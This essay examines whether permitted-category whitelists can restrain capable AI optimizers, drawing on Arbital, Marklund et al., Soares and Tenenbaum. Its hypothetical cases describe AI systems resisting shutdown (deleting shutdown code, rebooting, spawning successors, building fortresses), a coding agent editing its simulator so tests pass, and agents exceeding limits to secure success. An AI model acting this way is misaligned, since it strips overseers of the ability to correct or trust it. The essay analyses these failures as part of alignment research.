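# Extreme solutions inside permitted categories: can a whitelist restrain a strong optimizer?

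## Permitting instead of forbidding

A permitted category, or whitelist, is a set of results or actions from which a machine may choose; everything else is off limits. Hospitals do something similar when they restrict doctors to an approved list of drugs, however promising an unapproved drug looks. In AI safety, the whitelist is one proposal for keeping a very capable system within bounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed it around 2016 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia, because he thought the more obvious method, a list of things the machine must not do, would fail against a system that searches hard enough.

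Such a system is an optimizer, which searches many options and picks one that scores highest, or near highest, on some criterion. A route planner that compares thousands of routes and returns the fastest is a modest example. The score comes from a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number (for the route planner, minus one for each minute on the road). Problems arise when the utility function leaves out something people care about. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* names the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be a weird extreme of what somebody asked for, or not an instance of it at all. For example, a machine that maximises human safety and nothing else would reduce human freedom to zero.

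In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a plan π leads to an outcome o with probability ρ(o | π), each outcome carries a reward r(o), and the system picks the plan with the largest expected reward, Σ ρ(o | π) r(o). The designer's real preferences are too complex to codify, so r is a stand-in for them. To prohibit something, the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward for outcomes that look bad, but the system still searches over every plan. A whitelist instead restricts which plans the system can search.

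### Why lists of forbidden behaviour fail

The usual illustration is a thought experiment in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness, and for a while it does pleasant things, such as organising files and helping landladies take out the garbage. When they add computing power, more plans come within its reach, including administering heroin. The programmers notice in time and attach a penalty of 100 units of utility to the AI giving people heroin, but the best remaining plan is then to give them cocaine. They penalise every drug on the current list of prohibited substances, and the AI starts planning research into a new one. After some work they find a definition that covers forcible drugging by machines in general, and the AI then plans to pay people to administer the heroin.

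After several patches, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. It keeps growing more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will, and only then finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

Each round has the same structure. In round i, the AI has a utility function U_i, whose best attainable plan is X_i. The programmers dislike X_i and add a penalty P_i, which gives them a new function U_{i+1} whose best plan looks acceptable. Then the range of available plans widens, and the optimum becomes X_{i+1}, which closely resembles X_i and differs from it by about as much as it takes to avoid P_i. This is the nearest unblocked strategy, the plan most like the forbidden one that the penalty doesn't cover. It can arise even if the AI doesn't value heroin itself. Heroin ranked high because it produced the brain states that earned the score,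 and things that closely resemble heroin tend to produce them too. The penalty removes one plan but leaves in place whatever made that plan attractive. Testing after each fix can also mislead the programmers, because the system works until the range of plans widens again.

Yudkowsky limits this claim to cases that meet three conditions. The system must search over consequences, or do something similar enough that when one route is blocked, it looks for others to the same end. The domain must be too rich to enumerate, and the designers must lack an exact specification of what they value there.

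*Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, when its search space is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies and they cannot easily use its known mechanics to prove that some event is impossible. Tic-Tac-Toe is not rich. It has nine squares and at most 362,880 orders in which to fill them, so a designer who forbids the centre square can check every alternative and confirm that no other square serves the same strategic purpose without counting as the "centre". A chess game between physical players is rich. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win one that chess manuals don't cover: bribing the opponent with candy, drugging him, switching the pieces while he looks away, and sabotaging the cameras so that he appears to have cheated.

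Chess, treated as pure logic in a universe of only a board and two players, shows why the condition about values matters. The game is too large for a person to work out, yet nobody spends years patching a chess program's criteria for good play, because the program has an exact definition of a win. Human welfare has no such definition. Even "poisonous", a single word in English, covers a very irregular region in the space of possible molecules, and Yudkowsky argues that "do this, but not in a weird, low-value way" is far more complex. A few labelled examples of what the speaker did not mean are unlikely to define that instruction precisely.

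Outside thought experiments, people and firms exploit loopholes in tax codes and regulations, as Yudkowsky notes, though he concedes that humans obeying the law are a poor analogy for an algorithm. A reader of Stuart Armstrong's post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* supplied a closer case. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back a share of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's heuristics led it to use warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. The organisers rewrote the rules to slow the exchange. By Lenat's account the rewrite opened more loopholes than it closed. One allowed a ship to sink itself once damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. This is a single program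 in a single game, but it has the ingredients Yudkowsky names: a search, a space of designs that the organisers could not survey, and rules that did not capture what they wanted from a fleet.

Marklund and colleagues prove a formal version of this worry. They illustrate it with a hypothetical coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for keeping outages rare and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could rule out any single failure they foresaw, but there are too many possible failures to list. Under the conditions of the proof, a safe reward function would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about the designer's preferences. The proof concerns a very capable agent that knows its environment and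 fully maximises its reward; random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions.

One reasonable reply is that a list can work even if it has gaps. *Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI would only ever subjugate humanity as a means to some other end, so if the designer penalizes that route more heavily than the harmless ones, the system will take a harmless one. This is right about any route the penalty covers, but in the heroin story, paying people to administer the drug incurred no penalty because nobody had thought to write one. The reply works best for broad, blunt penalties that are hard to get around, and it gets weaker as the system gets better at getting around them.

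### Learning from the patches

Yudkowsky's wider term for this sort of difficulty is patch resistance. Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes will make it reappear somewhere else, though he says explicitly that such a problem may still have a solution. He traces most alleged cases either to the complexity of what people want, as with happiness, or to the fact that some intermediate steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. His example of the second is a shutdown button. The programmers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it. They penalise deletion, so the AI writes another function that reboots it after shutdown. They penalise running after shutdown, so it builds a separate agent to carry on the work while it is technically off.

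An example from AI history suggests what a real solution might look like. A burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm, so if an alarm goes off, news of an earthquake should make a burglary seem less likely. Researchers who tried to capture this in formal logic had to keep adding special cases. Bayesian networks gave the right inferences compactly and made those special cases unnecessary, because they represent the causal structure that the logical rules left out.

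Armstrong similarly suggests treating the patches as examples and having the system learn what they have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner adds the rule "don't break any white vases". The robot then breaks a blue one, so the owner adds a rule for blue vases, followed by rules for other kinds of vase. A robot that inferred the purpose of these rules would stop breaking vases. A more ambitious version starts with a more varied list (don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, don't obey orders from a drunk human), in the hope that the system will infer rules nobody mentioned, such as one against imprisoning small children. Armstrong left open whether any set of examples would be enough for this, and whether the system might learn to manipulate the human instead.

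One commenter on Armstrong's post observed that neural networks tend to settle on simple, smooth rules, which favours "don't break vases" over a rule with a clause for each colour. Another replied that this helps only where the intended rule is also the simpler one. If a person gives reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" will often be the simplest account that fits the data, and it is the account the designers least want the system to act on. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post. The idea still has some merit, since people do generalise from a handful of scoldings. But it relies on the quality of the generalisation instead of the completeness of the list, and an optimizer will search for errors in the generalisation just as it searched for gaps in the list.

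Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who favoured systems that choose their actions by predicting what a human would approve of, raised a different objection in a comment on Arbital. He accepted the argument but wrote that nobody sensible would build a machine to maximise X minus some ad hoc exceptions, "because that looks totally doomed". He thought that if a goal defies explicit definition, people should build a system that does not maximise an explicit definition. Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed about whether advanced systems would take the maximum of anything over a rich space. He expected that approval-based designs would do so somewhere, once their architecture was spelled out.

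Christiano is probably right that few serious teams would set out to write the heroin list, but the problem does not depend on handwritten lists. Marklund and colleagues count a reward function learned from human feedback as a fixed objective, and their result covers it as long as the reward depends only on outcomes. Their theorem does not cover a system that scores actions directly, as Christiano preferred, and he and Yudkowsky could not settle whether such a system avoids the problem.

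### Approved categories and limited tasks

Yudkowsky concluded that an AI should work inside categories of strategy and result that people have actively approved. A blacklist would instead allow every conceivable plan except the known bad ones. The two arrangements differ most when the system becomes more capable, because a blacklist allows each newly conceivable plan until someone forbids it. With a whitelist, the plan needs approval first, so an oversight by the designers usually only deprives them of a useful option.

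That drawback is acceptable only if the machine has a modest job. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, humanlike abilities, that carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own authority. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of a machine that can paint all the cars on Earth pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. It should also not paint everything in sight to be sure of covering every possible car, or run over people who stand between the painter and the car.

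He gives several reasons why such a machine might be safer than a sovereign. It can ask its user questions before and during the work. It needs only enough power for the job, so its builders can leave some abilities out. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky's principle is "don't run the search", rather than run a dangerous search and hope for a good answer, though he adds that such limits are harder to design than they look, because a system can often derive a particular skill from more general ones. The machine also needs a smaller specification. Telling it what it means to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but may be much easier than telling it everything that matters to people. A whitelist suits this kind of machine because people can show it examples of a burrito or a pink car, which they can't do for the whole long-term future. (How a system might learn a narrow category from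 such examples is a separate problem.) Yudkowsky described the gain as going from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

The limited task has drawbacks. A genie gives its users great power, and so tempts them, for as long as they use it. Christiano thought the design added too little safety to justify requiring a human in every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. A system that predicted what the human would say could skip most of the consultations. Yudkowsky thought it more than 50% likely that a sovereign is a lot harder to build safely than a genie. Neither had experimental evidence, so the exchange is best read as two informed guesses about which part of the problem is hard.

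Suppose the task is limited and the category approved. This rules out heroin, cocaine and the paid accomplices, provided nobody approved them. The machine must still rank the plans that qualify, whether by cost, speed or certainty of success. Poisonous pink paint still qualifies as pink paint, and it may be the cheapest. Yudkowsky recognised this problem in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, which says that even a simple and narrow category might contain dangerous members that enough optimisation would find. Approval removes the options nobody listed, but does it also remove the extreme options within an approved category?

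## What is still optimised inside a permitted category

By itself, approval leaves the extreme options in place. A whitelist settles which options an optimizer may choose from, but not how it chooses among them. What remains is the problem

maximise s(x) over x in C

Here x is an option (a plan together with its results), C is the permitted category, and s is the selection criterion, which ranks the permitted options. The designers put their effort into C, for instance by collecting examples of acceptable burritos or pink cars. This doesn't constrain s, so two machines with the same category can behave very differently if one ranks its options by cost and the other by speed.

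Designers can't avoid the issue by leaving s out. If C contains a million acceptable ways to bring somebody a strawberry, the machine can carry out only one, so something has to pick it, even if only the order in which the plans come up. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* says a concept sorts states of the world into instances and non-instances, such as edible strawberries and plastic ones. For a satisficer, a system that accepts any result that is good enough, the concept marks out the set of worlds to steer into. A utility function is more general because it can also rank the worlds inside that set. When people supply only the concept, the ranking comes from somewhere else. A commenter asked how communicating a goal concept differs from communicating a goal, and the answer was that a goal is a concept given to a system that will then optimise for it.

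### Why the best member is often an extreme one

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to set the unconstrained aspects to extreme values. Arbital, which reports this observation, gives the example that the universe with the most possible paperclips contains no humans. The objective does not mention humans, but their matter and the space they occupy could be used for paperclips.

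A small case shows how thorough the effect can be. Describe a strawberry by ten features, such as its weight, sweetness and water content. For each feature, people approve a range, which can be rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Any strawberry with all ten features in range belongs to C. The machine must find the cheapest one, and the cost is linear:

cost(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₀x₁₀

Each feature adds to the cost separately. If cᵢ is positive, the machine cuts the cost most by lowering xᵢ to −1, and if cᵢ is negative, by raising xᵢ to 1. The cheapest strawberry therefore has all ten features at an end of their range. A feature that changes the cost by a hundredth of a penny goes just as far as one that changes it by a pound. Only a feature with a coefficient of exactly zero can take any value in its range without changing the cost.

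Every feature of this strawberry lies within limits that people approved, but nobody may ever have seen the combination. If the ten features varied evenly and independently, a strawberry picked at random would have a 0.1¹⁰ chance, or one in ten billion, of having all ten in the cheapest tenth of their ranges, but the cost-minimiser picks such a strawberry every time. This is why Arbital distinguishes edge instantiation from ordinary vagueness. A vague instruction allows many results, and one picked at random might be a surprise, whereas an optimizer systematically tends to pick from the edge.

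The example favours an extreme result by assuming a linear cost and a separate range for each feature. If the cost of each feature were lowest in the middle of its range (say, because very small and very large strawberries are both awkward to pick), the cheapest strawberry would be an ordinary one. The shape of the category matters too. Suppose people approve only strawberries within a distance of 1 from the typical one, measured across all ten features, and every feature has the same coefficient. The cheapest strawberry then has each feature at 1/√10, a little under a third of the way from the middle of its range to the end. It still lies on the boundary of the category, but most people would call it a normal strawberry.

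Arbital presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis, and the argument for it has two premises. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. Intelligence alone therefore won't lead it to do what people meant. The second is that human values are complex, which makes them hard to specify completely. If a specification were complete, its highest-scoring extreme would be what people wanted.

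### What might do the ranking

The best-known illustration, which Arbital recounts, involves the number of instances. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard once suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which a machine could learn from pictures of smiling people. He hoped this goal would lead the machine to make people happy. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine would fill all the space it could ever reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. If the machine has an amount of matter M and each face takes an amount m, it can make M/m faces, and because the goal doesn't specify their size, it can make more by shrinking them. A molecular smiley face is arguably a misclassified member of the category, which a narrower boundary would exclude, but the machine would then make the smallest faces that the new boundary allowed.

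Arbital gives the example of a machine told to fill a cauldron, based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. In the crudest version, the machine's utility function rises with the amount of water, so 4,000 buckets score higher than 4 and the machine floods the workplace. The designer then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, but it uses its 50 kilograms to build helpers, which build more helpers and flood the workplace anyway. Asking for a fixed amount of water removes the pressure to add more, but Arbital shows that the machine is still under pressure to make it more certain that the cauldron is full.

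The next attempt is a utility function with only two values: 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water, and 0 otherwise. More water now earns nothing. But the machine can't be sure that any plan will work, so it compares plans by their expected utility. If a plan succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

With a two-valued function, the machine ranks plans by their probability of success. Adding four buckets of water and shutting down might succeed 99.9% of the time. Building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one breaks or something removes the water, might raise this to 99.99%. The machine therefore chooses the second plan and floods the workplace again.

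The gain is only 0.0009, but nothing in the utility function offsets it. Suppose that each further round of helpers cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten. The second round then adds 0.00009 and the third 0.000009. The gain never reaches zero, so the machine always has a reason to build more. A penalty of 0.0001 per round would stop it after the first. Even a very small penalty on effort therefore helps a great deal here, provided the designer knows what to penalise. Damage to the workplace doesn't count against a plan unless the penalty covers it.

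Selecting for low cost therefore discourages helpers and other elaborate precautions, but it also favours savings whose harms aren't counted, which is how poisonous pink paint could be chosen. Selecting for speed has a similar effect. If the task is to give Sally a strawberry, the quickest way may be to snatch one from a passer-by. Arbital deliberately separates this problem from that of explaining what a strawberry is, and rightly so, because a stolen strawberry is still a strawberry. No refinement of the concept would exclude it, so the system also needs a restriction on methods.

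A designer could have the machine rank options by how well they fit the category, so that it looks for the best example of a strawberry. This would help if the score measured how ordinary an example is, but a score learned from data may instead measure whatever distinguishes strawberries from other things. The highest-scoring option could then be redder and more evenly seeded than any real strawberry, much as a caricature exaggerates whatever sets a face apart. A yes-or-no test of membership avoids this, but the machine then needs some other criterion for choosing among the members.

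### Why "good enough" is not enough

Under all of these criteria, the machine looks for the best option. The natural alternative is a true satisficer, which carries out the first plan it finds with an expected utility of at least 0.999. Unlike the two-valued cauldron filler, it does not try to maximise anything, including its probability of success.

Flooding the room also passes this test, as does adding four buckets and shutting down, so the outcome depends on which plan the machine considers first. The part of the machine that proposes plans may itself be optimising something. Arbital gives the example of a plan-proposing algorithm that tries to minimise its use of disk space. If "keep pouring" takes less space to write down than "add four buckets, check the level and shut down safely", the satisficer may receive the flooding plan first and accept it. Here s is the length of the plan's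 description, which nobody chose as a goal and which has nothing to do with water. One such stage anywhere in the process is enough to cause this problem.

A satisficer might also build a maximiser. If creating another system that maximises expected utility is a simple way to reach 0.999, that counts as good enough. Arbital mentions a proof, with some surprising caveats, that a satisficer can build a successor that is also a satisficer, but the proof doesn't rule out building something else. The instruction "don't try so hard" would have to apply to every stage of the machine's thinking and to every system it creates, and nobody had worked out how to state it that way.

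A hidden stage can produce an extreme result only if it searches a wide range of plans and its criterion happens to favour a harmful one. A preference for short plans will often favour dull and harmless ones, so the argument does not show that satisficers generally go wrong. But the threshold itself provides no protection, because it does not distinguish the bucket plan from the flood.

Arbital concludes that builders need at least one of three things, unless they find another solution. They could give the system a utility function that covers everything people care about, which would leave no important variable free, but a limited task was supposed to make that unnecessary. They could build a system that optimises only mildly at every stage. Or they could build one that avoids large effects on the world, though this had no adequate formal definition. Avoiding large effects would still not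 rule out every result that only technically meets a request, since putting a plastic strawberry in Sally's bowl changes the world about as little as putting a real one there.

### Two strawberries on a plate

Yudkowsky's favourite test case combines these pressures in one task, though its wording has varied. The simplest version, in Arbital, asks only for a strawberry, "and not a fake plastic strawberry either". It concerns only the concept of a strawberry, not side effects. By February 2018 he was using a much harder version. In MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), he says that one task contains almost all the difficulty of aligning an AI: "Make two strawberries identical down to the cellular (but not molecular) level."

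He says he chose cellular copying because it is clearly physically possible but would force the AI to invent its own biotechnology. The task also raises no deep moral question. He later restates the task as putting two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe, and estimates that this is 90% of the work, if not 99%.

The version people usually discuss adds an instruction to stop. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares gives the task as "place the two strawberries on a plate", followed by "and then do nothing else". He says that copying the cells requires a capable system, and that getting strawberries instead of something else shows that people can direct it. Stopping afterwards shows either that it is corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown from its operators, or that it has a very good grasp of what people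 mean by doing nothing.

A machine asked to make a strawberry could go to extremes in the strawberry itself, the means it uses, or what it does afterwards. Whether to blame the optimizer or the request depends on how the request is worded.

| | A request for an ordinary second strawberry | Yudkowsky's task |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme member | The optimizer adds any exact copying, whether of cells or of molecules. | The request requires matching cells. The optimizer adds matching molecules. |
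| Extreme means | The optimizer adds any new technology. | The request requires new biotechnology. The optimizer adds extras, such as further AIs. |
| Extreme aftermath | The optimizer adds guards around the plate and resistance to shutdown. | The optimizer adds the same things, although the request forbids them. |

The new biotechnology is weak evidence of edge instantiation, because Yudkowsky picked the task so that nothing simpler would work. The molecular copy is stronger evidence, because an ordinary berry (or, in his version, a cellular copy) would have satisfied the request. An optimizer would make a molecular copy if it ranked its results by how closely the two strawberries matched, but not if it ranked them by how few resources they used.

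The aftermath is the most serious of the three, and it comes from the pressure towards certainty. In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky lists things that would make the job more convenient for the machine, including building its own superintelligences, preventing anyone from shutting it down, and putting giant fortresses around the strawberries to push the probability of success as close to 1 as possible. The cauldron filler follows the same reasoning, but with fewer resources.

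These plans also fit within a category of approved results. Suppose the category contains every world in which two matching strawberries sit on a plate. It then includes a world with a fortress around the plate and a world in which the machine has disabled everyone who might move it. Even an extremely precise description of the strawberries can leave the rest of the world unspecified. The instruction "do nothing else" is an attempt to constrain the rest, but people can't point to examples of "nothing else" as easily as they can point to strawberries.

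Soares doubts that training would reliably teach a machine this kind of restraint. He imagines a team that trains its AI in simulated worlds to let certain characters remove it from the game, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. The training works until the system becomes good at reasoning far outside the situations it was trained on. It then resists shutdown, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and it has learned to reason about that much more thoroughly than it has learned restraint. Soares was predicting how systems that did not yet exist would behave, and he supports the prediction mainly by analogy with human evolution. Commenters on his essay disputed the analogy at length.

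### Objections to the task

Several people have argued that the strawberry task is a poor test. One critic called it an unnatural thing to want. He thought it would be very hard to raise a human whose main value in life was to duplicate a single strawberry, and he expected AI systems to acquire their values in a broadly similar way, through rewards that strengthen whatever habits of thought led to success. Those habits persist after one success, so a system that had learned to breed one puppy would have the same reasons to breed another, and to keep itself running so that it could. On this view, an AI that makes lots of dogs would be far easier to build than one that makes two strawberries and stops. The difficulty of the strawberry task might therefore be weak evidence about how hard it is to make AI safe.

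The objection has some force against the task as a benchmark, but it offers little reassurance about permitted categories. If training tends to produce systems that keep going, the number of instances again becomes a selection criterion, even when the request says "one". Another participant replied that some goals may well be easier to instil than others, but this doesn't help determine which goal a system has once it becomes very capable.

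A related criticism is that "without undesirable side effects" hides a lot of complexity. The concept of an agent's preferences may have a fairly short mathematical description, so a system that learned what its users want could be easier to build than one that does a small job and leaves everything else alone. Defenders of the limited task replied that a system that learned preferences would have to infer what people want in situations far beyond its training data, and that the people who rate its answers can be fooled. One defender conceded that the limited task might not be strictly easier, but still preferred it for the first powerful systems, partly because he didn't think anyone could finish the more ambitious project within a year or two of learning to build them. He also thought that getting human values 95% right could turn out far worse than getting the strawberry task 95% right.

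An AI that shared human values might also refuse the task, which is to copy a piece of fruit and then stand by. About 6,500 people die every hour, and a machine that could invent new biotechnology might save many of them. A benevolent AI could therefore fail the test, but the test is meant for a genie, not a sovereign. Soares's explanation of the last clause allows for a machine that stops because its operators told it to, whatever it might think of the order.

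Other critics asked what "nothing else" could mean, since the atoms have to come from somewhere and the computers give off heat. The reply was that the machine should not steer the large-scale state of the world. People could put the necessary resources in a room, or even a football stadium, and let the machine work there. One critic preferred the Wozniak test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar home with whatever is there, because anyone could check whether it had affected anything outside the house. But making coffee requires little optimization. A person could steer the robot by remote control and easily tell if it was doing something wrong.

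The defender who had proposed the room also suggested making the machine think only about a small volume of space. Someone objected that a system building nanotechnology in a one-metre cube, with no regard for anything outside it, might release enormous amounts of waste heat. This is another case of Russell's observation, with the whole world outside the cube as the free variable. The answer was to keep the system only slightly more capable than people, put the cube somewhere like Antarctica, and watch for toxic waste. These precautions might work because the heat would be an accidental side effect. A machine that doesn't think about the people outside won't try to hide its waste from them, whereas a machine that built a fortress would design it specifically to keep them out. But the proposal depends on controlling what a system thinks about, and its author admitted that he didn't know what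 research would make that possible.

The most practical objection is that copying a strawberry is just a very large engineering project. One commenter suggested that researchers could start with genetically identical ovules and learn to grow them into fruit away from the plant, as others have partly done with tomatoes. They would strip the strawberry's genome to a minimum and raise the fruit in the dark, in microgravity and at a constant temperature, while controlling its growth hormones from outside. They would then fix one source of variation after another until two fruits came out the same. He guessed that this would take a thousand people a hundred years and involve millions of fiddly details, but no great insight.

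Others doubted the plan. Small differences between cells grow as the cells divide, so the researchers might need a way to control growth inside the fruit. The commenter accepted that parts of his plan would fail in ways he couldn't foresee. The deeper disagreement was about how people and AI would share the work. If the job consists of many small problems, people could hand them to AI systems one at a time and step in whenever a system got stuck. A sceptic replied that choosing the right small problems is the hard part. In his view, a person without a deep understanding of the new field would be about as useful as someone with no university mathematics offering proof strategies to the mathematician Terence Tao.

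This matters for whitelists because the cauldron argument depends on a machine that plans the whole job and looks for ways to make success more certain, even if the job is easy and involves no biotechnology. If the engineers are right, people can get the strawberries without building such a machine. Each AI system could work on one step, such as holding a hormone at a steady level, and people could inspect the result before the next step began. A system with such a small job would have little occasion to plan fortresses. If the sceptic is right, people will have to give the machine larger parts of the plan, and it will have more room to choose how to make success more certain.

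## Learning a narrow category from examples

However people divide the work, somebody has to explain to the machine what a strawberry is, and the natural way is to show it examples. But any set of examples fits many categories. Arbital illustrates this with a game in which one player thinks of a category of numbers and the other proposes numbers to test. Suppose the first player says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28.

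The simplest category that fits 3, 5, 13 and 19 is "odd numbers", but it also contains −1 and 9^999, which have little else in common with 3 and 19. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" excludes them. "Primes from 3 to 19" also excludes 9 and 15, but is slightly more complicated. The narrowest category is the list itself, which allows nothing new. A conservative concept boundary is a simple boundary around approved examples that includes as few other things as possible. Yudkowsky counts both "odd numbers from 3 to 19" and "primes from 3 to 19" as conservative.

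He expects that a machine would by default learn the simplest rule that separates the approved examples from the rejected ones, such as "odd numbers". Hibbard's molecular smiley face corresponds to 9^999, because it has whatever feature separated the smiling pictures from the others but none of the other features that the smiling pictures shared. A conservative boundary might admit only smiles on human heads.

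Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for MIRI, explain why neither the simplest nor the narrowest concept that fits a set of examples is much use. They imagine showing a machine detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make more screwdrivers. With the simplest concept, it might make extremely tiny ones because they are cheap to make. With the narrowest, it might make none, because it would accept only the 10,000 it had seen and could not copy any of them to the precision of the scan. They wanted something in between, but weren't sure that "conservative concept" had a single natural meaning.

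### The size principle

Cognitive science offers one way to make the idea precise. Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, modelled how people learn a category from a few positive examples. He assumed that somebody draws the examples at random from the category, with every member equally likely. If a category h has |h| members, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|, so a set X of n independent draws has the likelihood

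p(X | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

as long as h contains all of them, and zero otherwise. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. For Yudkowsky's four positive examples, counting only numbers up to 100, it gives these results:

| Category | Members | Likelihood of the four draws |
|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 |
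| 3, 5, 13 and 19 only | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The examples favour the primes over the odd numbers by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1. If the category were all the odd numbers, four random draws would be very unlikely to all be primes below 20. The evidence that the category excludes 9 and 15 is much weaker, since the examples favour the primes over "odd numbers from 3 to 19" by less than 3 to 1.

Unfortunately, the same arithmetic favours the bare list over the primes by (7/4)⁴, or about 9 to 1. Size alone will always lead the learner back to the examples it has already seen. In Tenenbaum's model, what prevents this is the prior, the probability that the learner gives each category before seeing any examples:

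posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The primes stay ahead only if their prior probability is more than 9.4 times that of the list. A modest preference for simple rules can easily produce a ratio that large. There are 3,921,225 different lists of four numbers up to 100, and a learner has no reason to favour this one before seeing the examples. There are only 325 unbroken runs of primes in the same range. Suppose the learner gives all the lists together the same prior probability as all the runs together, and divides each share equally. The run from 3 to 19 then starts out about 12,000 times as probable as the list, and is still about 1,300 times as probable after four examples.

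More examples can overturn this preference. If further draws produced only the same four numbers, the list would become more probable than the primes at the seventeenth draw. The learner would be right to switch, because seventeen draws from the seven primes would miss the other three only about once in 13,500 attempts.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's page asked whether the list is more complex than the primes. Four numbers take little space to write down, whereas "prime" needs a definition, and the commenter thought it would take more examples to justify the definition's length. That is right for a learner that starts from nothing, but if the learner already uses the concept of a prime elsewhere, the word adds almost no length. Simplicity therefore depends on the concepts a learner already has, and a machine with unfamiliar concepts could draw a boundary that is simple for it but bizarre to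 its users.

Tenenbaum tested his model on eight people, who saw examples and rated how likely each of 30 other numbers was to belong to the same category. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the other powers of two and rejected almost everything else, although "even numbers" also fits the examples. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers close by, and their confidence faded within two or three numbers of either end of the range. The full model averages over 5,083 candidate categories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that always chose the smallest category containing the examples, and so accepted only 16 when shown 16, accounted for 47%.

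The low figure means that people don't generalise by choosing the smallest category. Doing so could still make sense for safety, since a designer may well want a machine to be more cautious than a person. But the figure suggests that such a machine would reject many things that people would accept.

The 2,600 to 1 ratio also depends on how the examples were chosen. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum explains that the size principle assumes random draws from the category. If the learner picks the objects and a teacher labels them, every category that fits the labels has the same likelihood, however large it is. Yudkowsky's game works this way. A player who asked mostly about small numbers would learn nothing about 101, so the answers give no reason to prefer the primes to the odd numbers. In his version, designers have to build in the preference for a narrow category.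 If they instead supplied random draws from the category, such as burritos bought from ordinary shops, the data would support that preference.

### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky's own test of the idea is to have a machine make a burrito that is really a burrito and safe to eat. People show the machine five burritos and five other things, and it must then make a sixth burrito. The sixth will differ from the first five at least in its molecules, so the category can't contain only those five. But it must be narrow enough to exclude a burrito containing botulinum toxin.

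If the machine learns the simplest boundary, people must give it a negative example for each poison. The ten examples don't require the rule "and not poisonous", so the simplest boundary leaves it out. If people show the machine a burrito poisoned with botulinum, it may learn to avoid botulinum but not ricin. If they add one with ricin, it may still permit radioactive iodine-131. The heroin story has the same problem, except that people add penalties instead of labelled examples. Conservatism is meant to let people show the machine good burritos, which happen not to be poisonous, without having to think of every poison.

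Tenenbaum's work on ranges suggests how this could happen. His example was healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol, each of which lies between some minimum and maximum that the learner doesn't know. Suppose n examples span a range r on one feature, and a new object lies a distance d beyond the end of that range. If the learner has no prior expectation about how wide the true range is, the probability that the new object belongs is

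(1 + d/r)^−(n−1)

For several independent features, the learner multiplies these terms together. If five burritos weigh between 300 and 400 grams, a 450-gram burrito has about a 20% chance of belonging to the category, and the chance falls below 50% at about 419 grams. With fifty burritos spanning the same range, it falls below 50% at about 401 grams. Six people who guessed such ranges from dots on a screen behaved in broadly this way. Their guesses extended further beyond the dots when the dots were widely spread, and less far when there were more dots.

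Another feature is the amount of botulinum toxin. All five burritos contain none, so r is zero, and so is the probability that a burrito with any toxin belongs to the category. The examples constrain the machine most on features where they don't vary, so they rule out botulinum toxin, ricin and iodine-131 without anyone having to mention them.

This works only if the machine treats the toxin as a separate feature. If it describes a burrito by its proportions of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, a lethal trace of botulinum will barely change the description. The rule also can't distinguish shared features that matter from those that don't. If all five burritos came wrapped in foil, it rejects a burrito wrapped in paper just as it rejects a poisoned one. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk, acknowledges that a conservative system might reject good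 sandwiches, but considers this less risky than accepting toxic ones.

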